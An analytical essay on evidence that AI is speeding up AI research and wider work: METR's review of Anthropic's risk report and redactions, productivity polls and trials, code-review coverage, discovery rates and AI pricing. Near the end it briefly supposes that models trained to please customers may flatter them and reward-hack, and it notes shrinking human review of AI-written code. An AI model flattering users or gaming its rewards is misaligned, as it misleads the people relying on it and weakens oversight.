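Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other resources seems to explain much of the acceleration. It remains unclear how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company also spends money on staff, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents is hard to classify. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on agents and they speed up its research, the gain comes from AI, but it would be recorded as higher spending.

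### Why the public trend looks steady

The best score on Epoch AI's public index began rising faster in 2024 and has risen at a roughly constant rate since, though one might expect a further acceleration if Anthropic doubled its pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time reasoning models were arriving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. In September 2026, Epoch put the index's rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

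The public trend line can stay straight even if the pace of progress at one company changes sharply, because the public frontier includes only the best model at each date, whoever built it. In the invented example below, company A gains 14 points every year, while company B gains 8 points a year for two years and then 16 a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
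| Company A | 100 | 114 | 128 | 142 | 156 |
| Company B | 100 | 108 | 116 | 132 | 148 |
| Best score | 100 | 114 | 128 | 142 | 156 |

Company B's acceleration doesn't appear in the bottom row. B would catch up in year 8, and the best score would then rise 16 points a year instead of 14. Nostalgebraist thinks something like this happened. In this account, OpenAI sped up first and led for a while, then Anthropic sped up, caught up and took the lead, but the frontier's rate of progress did not double twice. Naam likewise attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to its coming from behind.

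Unreleased models explain a little more. Epoch can score a model only when outsiders can use it. If a company always released its models three months after finishing them, the public line would have the same shape as the internal one but run three months late. A recent acceleration would therefore be missing from public data at first, but it would appear later unless the delay kept growing. dprkay estimates that two of the unreleased models were only about 1.6 or 1.7 points ahead of public models from the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

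The two indices also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and work by agents, while progress on difficult mathematics drives more of Epoch's index at the top. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop. But a company could also improve fastest at whatever its own index contains. Nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's change of pace in Epoch's scores as well, so the choice of tests cannot fully explain it.

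The steady public trend is evidence against the strong claim that AI assistance is already speeding up frontier progress across the industry. It is much weaker evidence against METR's estimate for one company. But if AI assistance is the main cause of the change at Anthropic, other companies with similar assistants should show the same change, and the frontier trend should eventually steepen.

### Why employees report much larger gains

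Anthropic's employees think AI has helped them far more than the index implies. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model in October 2026 estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that with Claude Mythos 5. The other figures in the table come from METR's assessment and Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff.

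| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimates with Mythos 5, some months before October | about 6 |
| Median staff estimate with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 4 |
| Rise in the capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 |

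METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. In an earlier METR trial, developers also misjudged their own speed. Anthropic thought the true effect in March was somewhat less than fourfold, and says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Even an accurate estimate of one person's output would not show how fast the company is moving. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done, so it did not save the company four years of an engineer's time. Counting such jobs by the time a person would have needed produces a very large gain, most of which may contribute little to the next model.

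The supply of computing power for experiments also limits the gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that making staff four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood doubted the fourfold speedup and guessed that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast.

Its conversion rate makes the figures in the table easier to compare. If the same proportional relation held at every speed, AI progress 1.7 times as fast would require staff to work about three and a half times as fast. If staff really worked twelve times as fast, AI progress would be about 2.7 times as fast, which is still within METR's range. So employees are probably exaggerating, but by less than the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests. The relation may also weaken at high speeds, in line with Amdahl's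 law.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Coding is only one part of research, so the estimate depends on how the parts combine. In one simple model, where coding has a one-third weight in a geometric mean and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude takes three lines to do what an engineer did in one, the real increase in code is less than threefold and the estimated increase in output falls to about 1.4 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

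### Who chooses the work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers still decide what the code should do and review it, though an automated reviewer, also a version of Claude, now reads proposed changes first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Claude's share of the code is evidence that it assists engineers a great deal, but that share could reach 100% without Claude ever choosing a project.

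Anthropic also measures success on loosely specified problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of such sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs had started crashing after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a short description of the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. Claude chose the method rather than just writing code to instructions, but a person supplied the goal, and the crashes provided a clear test of success. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so the 76% figure also depends on how reliable those judgments are.

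A newer index is meant to measure responsibility more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index is easy to repeat, but any bias the models have about their own contribution could affect the results. This figure comes closer to measuring autonomy than any other Anthropic has published, but leading a supervised project is different from choosing which projects the company should pursue.

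Todd, whose chart thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The published change is consistent with very different dates, depending on the growth curve assumed. If Claude's share of the work keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August. If the share follows an S-curve, with the odds multiplying by the same factor every six months, it passes 90% by February 2027. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that Claude may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work first.

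OpenAI's data on how reliably agents work alone are less impressive. In September 2026, the company published its agents' success rates on real internal research tasks, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person, and it updated them in November. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for broken tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Similar data from Google DeepMind give about nine minutes.

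Extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three to four times, which fits Naam's point that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts predicted.

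Unreliable agents can still save a lot of time. As noted above, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and needs ten minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. On average this takes 107 minutes instead of 180, so the researcher works about 1.7 times as fast. If explaining and checking take an hour, the average rises to 157 minutes, and the researcher saves only 23 minutes. A company's gain therefore depends on how quickly its staff can recognise a bad result, as well as on the success rate.

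In METR's interviews, Anthropic's staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration METR measured came from a loop in which people still set the direction. That loop can still compound if better assistants help people build even better ones. Anthropic argues that this would happen even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each researcher could direct more and more work. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

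### What could slow the next year

METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data that might stop progress over the following 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them, though this does not prove that none exists. It therefore sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its present view.

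As the growth models above show, a doubled rate also does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic gave METR forecasts for a future model and data on algorithmic progress, which may help settle whether it can. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic removed its analysis of the bottlenecks and its algorithmic estimates from the public version.

### What Anthropic disclosed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Readers can examine the rise in the index but cannot check much of the case for attributing it to AI. METR also acknowledges that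 it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. It planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors might welcome evidence that the company was pulling ahead. But Anthropic's public figures had been lower than METR's, which is hard to explain if the company was trying to exaggerate.

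Anthropic had also discussed its pace in its risk reports, where it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The February 2026 report concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so create danger, well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

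By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, which Anthropic uses as a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

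METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. The estimates are close enough to the threshold that the answer depends on what counts toward it. METR's estimate of roughly twofold acceleration includes every cause. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, its own effect is closer to 1.7, plus whatever help it was already giving before October 2025.

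Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

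That reason is credible for withholding a training method, but less so for overall figures. A competitor would learn little about how to copy a company's progress from the share of it due to AI or the length of each round of development. Naam, who wants every AI company to publish such data, calls the redactions irresponsible and cites OpenAI's task records as the standard. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

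## Output and prices outside AI companies

Most programming, research and office work happens outside AI companies, where outsiders can check more of the evidence than they can at Anthropic. If AI brings efficiency gains, this work should be getting done faster and more cheaply. Whether workers also produce more of what people want depends on the parts that AI does not speed up.

### From writing code to using it

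In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the main program. Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

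By the end, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The order itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, kept rising with practice, and had roughly doubled after nine months. Part of the rise was a company-wide trend that could have had other causes. After allowing for that trend, He and colleagues estimated that output rose to about 1.5 times its starting level, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

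Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. None of the checks measures the value of the added code. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in new projects and by 12% in older ones, though the latter figure is uncertain. The researchers therefore treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical firm would gain.

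Human review did not keep pace with the extra code. The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers' coverage rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure would not capture faults that take years to cause trouble.

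*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same pattern across 224 organisations with AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked what happened to the extra code. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

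| What developers produced | Multiple after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them, and the data cannot show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

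Amdahl's law applies at each stage, so the speedup shrinks along the chain. If AI makes 60% of a job ten times faster, 100 hours of work takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours, so the job goes about 2.2 times as fast. If that job is 60% of the work of bringing out a product, and nothing else changes, the product takes 68% as long, a speedup of about 1.5 times. If bringing out the product is in turn 60% of the work of winning a customer, the speedup falls to about 1.2 times.

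Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple model where the two matter equally at the start, ten times as much AI output with the same human effort raises total output by only 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. This ceiling holds only while people do the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied was already handing review to AI, and if automated reviewers became as good as people, one of the limits on output would disappear.

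In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten survey respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share reporting any effect on their organisation's operating profit was essentially unchanged from a year earlier. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The share reporting any effect doesn't capture growth in the effect at firms that already had one. A real productivity gain can also leave profits unchanged, because when every competitor cuts its costs, prices may fall and customers benefit instead.

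### How badly people judge their own speed

The productivity half of McKinsey's survey depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR chose at random whether to allow AI tools.

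The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The trial covered a setting where AI had little to add, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code. Even so, the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to distrust self-reports elsewhere, including the Slack polls at Anthropic.

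METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that, with AI, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the first ranges from 38% less time to 9% more and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from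 80 hours to 44, but if the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial finds no gain. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

The 2026 data therefore make the earlier slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but they don't establish how large the speed-up is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports signs of "material acceleration" with newer models but calls the trial method unreliable. METR's other methods also have problems. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to judge 5,305 work sessions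 by seven of its staff and found that AI had made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound.

### Whether discoveries are coming faster

Counting discoveries also avoids relying on self-reports. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to look for a change in the pace of discovery. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers expect that some mistakes remain.

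The change is clearest in computer security, where people have reported far more flaws in widely used software.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Many of the new flaws in cURL and OpenSSL are recorded as AI discoveries, but only a small share of those in Firefox and Microsoft products are. Many of the flaws are minor. Of 15 cURL flaws linked to AI in the records, 12 were rated low severity. According to one database, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number reported rose 45%. Attackers may need more time, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

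Cunningham and Rush think discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated, but they find it hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this doesn't necessarily mean more results. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that output on the same server had grown fastest in AI itself, with no sign that papers contained more figures, tables or theorems. Solutions to well-known problems are better evidence. AI helped solve three from established lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which it found a counterexample. The Millennium Prize results described above are not included in that count and would strengthen the case for acceleration.

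Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven records of progress in algorithms. These records bear most directly on an intelligence explosion, because the software loop depends on better algorithms and two of the seven concern neural network training. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Only one accepted change is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

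This is surprising, because a computer can easily score most of these tasks and AI has done well on such tasks elsewhere. Cunningham and Rush suggest several explanations. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Algorithms may be harder for language models to improve. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, though that can't explain Stockfish, whose development is public. Some of the records are too sparse to show a change in 2026. The leading entry in a text compression contest dates from October 2023, and the developer of one commercial solver publishes its gains only once a year. The flat records are therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, but they count against a large acceleration in public work on algorithms, even where results can be scored reliably.

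### The price of a token and the price of a task

AI services generally charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 list prices and found that a given model's price per token falls only about 7% a year. But new models offer more ability at a similar price. After adjusting for ability, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range from 10% to 59%.

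That fall came in steps as new models appeared, and Zhu found no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. The estimate also depends on how far apart the benchmarks place the models. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the ability scale may have leaked into training data. Without those six, the models' ranking hardly changes, but the estimated fall shrinks to about 30% a year.

A buyer cares more about the cost of a finished task than about the price per token. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens too. If the price per token falls by 40% but the task takes three times as many tokens, its cost rises by 80%. Zhu's estimates of the quality-adjusted price per completed task were too imprecise to distinguish a fall from a rise, partly because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

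Other researchers report very steep falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, even allowing for the extra tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of 13. At that rate, a task that costs $13 today would cost $1 in a year, whereas a 40% fall would bring it to $7.80.

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each estimate includes. The steep estimates track the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard, while Zhu's index covers models of every standard. *The Price of Progress* found a decline smaller by almost a factor of two when it included all models instead of only those with the best value. Zhu's data on tasks also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's trend, so they cannot refute it. Buyers can probably get last year's results for far less, but they may save nothing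 if they always want the best model.

The distinction matters for a dispute with Ord over whether the cost of running AI will be a lasting burden on progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of any given capability falls quickly. This argument works well for capabilities that already exist, but a company trying to extend the frontier has to pay the frontier price each time.

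Cheaper AI can also lead customers to spend more. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

Falling prices are evidence of efficiency gains, but they cannot show whether each gain makes the next one easier. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so falling prices do not directly measure the returns to research effort.

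### Whether skill at AI research carries over

AI could become very good at AI research without becoming good at most other work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build their successors. But he argues that automating AI research would not soon produce a system that surpasses people at everything, because most skills need practice and AI companies lack the data for that practice.

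Reed argues that language models write code well because the internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, whereas for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning a job from those to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write persuasively about the board game Dominion and still play it badly. He also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

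Reed thinks the relevant data for many tasks do not exist at all, and that a company with no data would not benefit even if future systems could learn from far fewer examples. A common reply is that they will, but a thousandfold improvement would still leave a skill that takes a million examples today needing a thousand.

He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. AI researchers working inside a data centre could not tell whether success in a simulation meant success outside it. Even in programming, where tests are unusually good, METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. In other cases, the information doesn't exist yet. A simulator can't copy people's choices about whether to buy a new product before they have made them. A system that improved itself in isolation would raise its scores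 faster than its usefulness, so Reed names the result after Goodhart's law.

The chess comparison also supports the other side. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or commentary, because the rules were enough to generate all the practice it needed. Programmers can build similar practice environments for software, spreadsheets and circuit design, where a computer can check much of the result. Patel found that AI-generated text has already improved training data.

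Even an imperfect simulation can reduce how much real practice a system needs. If a system needs 10,000 attempts to learn a job and simulated practice can replace 95% of them, the company has to arrange only 500 real ones. Engineers can also use those real attempts to find and correct errors in the simulation. Varied practice might even teach a system to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly once it is at work. Reed objects that researchers would need a diverse set of real problems to choose the best learning method. But they could keep some real jobs out of training and see which method learns them fastest, which would take much less data than practising every job.

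How well this reply works depends on whether people can write down the rules. They can for the behavior of a circuit, but not for how investors will respond to a new company or how voters will respond to a candidate. Reed seems right that work which depends on such responses requires some practice in the world, though he has not shown how much.

His argument is weaker for AI research, because AI companies have records of their own experiments and a model can run new ones on the same computers. His argument is therefore compatible with the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The largest training runs are an exception, because each company does only a few and a model gets little practice at planning them.

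### The loop through the economy

If many skills need practice in the world, selling AI becomes part of improving it. The loop has four steps:

1. A company sells a model, and customers use it for their own work.
2. The revenue pays for more computing power.
3. Customers' corrections and complaints show where the model fails, and their spending shows which jobs are worth doing well.
4. The company turns those jobs into training tasks and scores, and the next model can do more work that somebody will pay for.

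The second step depends on demand growing faster than prices fall. If the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year, customers must buy 13 times as much of that work to keep the seller's revenue from it constant. The twentyfold rise in spending per developer at one company shows that demand can grow that fast for a while. But if most of the extra code never reaches users or raises profits, customers will eventually have less reason to keep increasing their budgets. The weak results outside AI companies could therefore slow those companies' own progress, even if their models continue to do well on benchmarks.

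The third and fourth steps supply objectives that an AI company might not think of, such as Coolblue's penalty for low demand forecasts. Customers keep bringing new jobs, so the model needs no open-ended goal of its own. Reed expects the owners of data about real work to gain bargaining power over AI companies. He also thinks AI companies may run businesses in some fields themselves instead of persuading customers to share their data.

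However, customers can reward only what they notice, so a model that flatters them may sell better than one that corrects them. Professionals miss things too, especially when they have twice as much to check. Training models to please customers could lead to the same reward hacking as training them to score well on a benchmark, though a customer who loses money has a strong reason to find out why.

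This loop is also slower than one that runs inside a data centre. The developers in the study by He and colleagues took about nine months to double their output, and a company needs time to build data centres with the money it earns. Investors can shorten the second delay by paying for computing power before the revenue arrives, but customers would still need time to gain experience. An acceleration that depended on this loop would also be hard to keep secret, because it would require rising sales and growing use outside AI companies.
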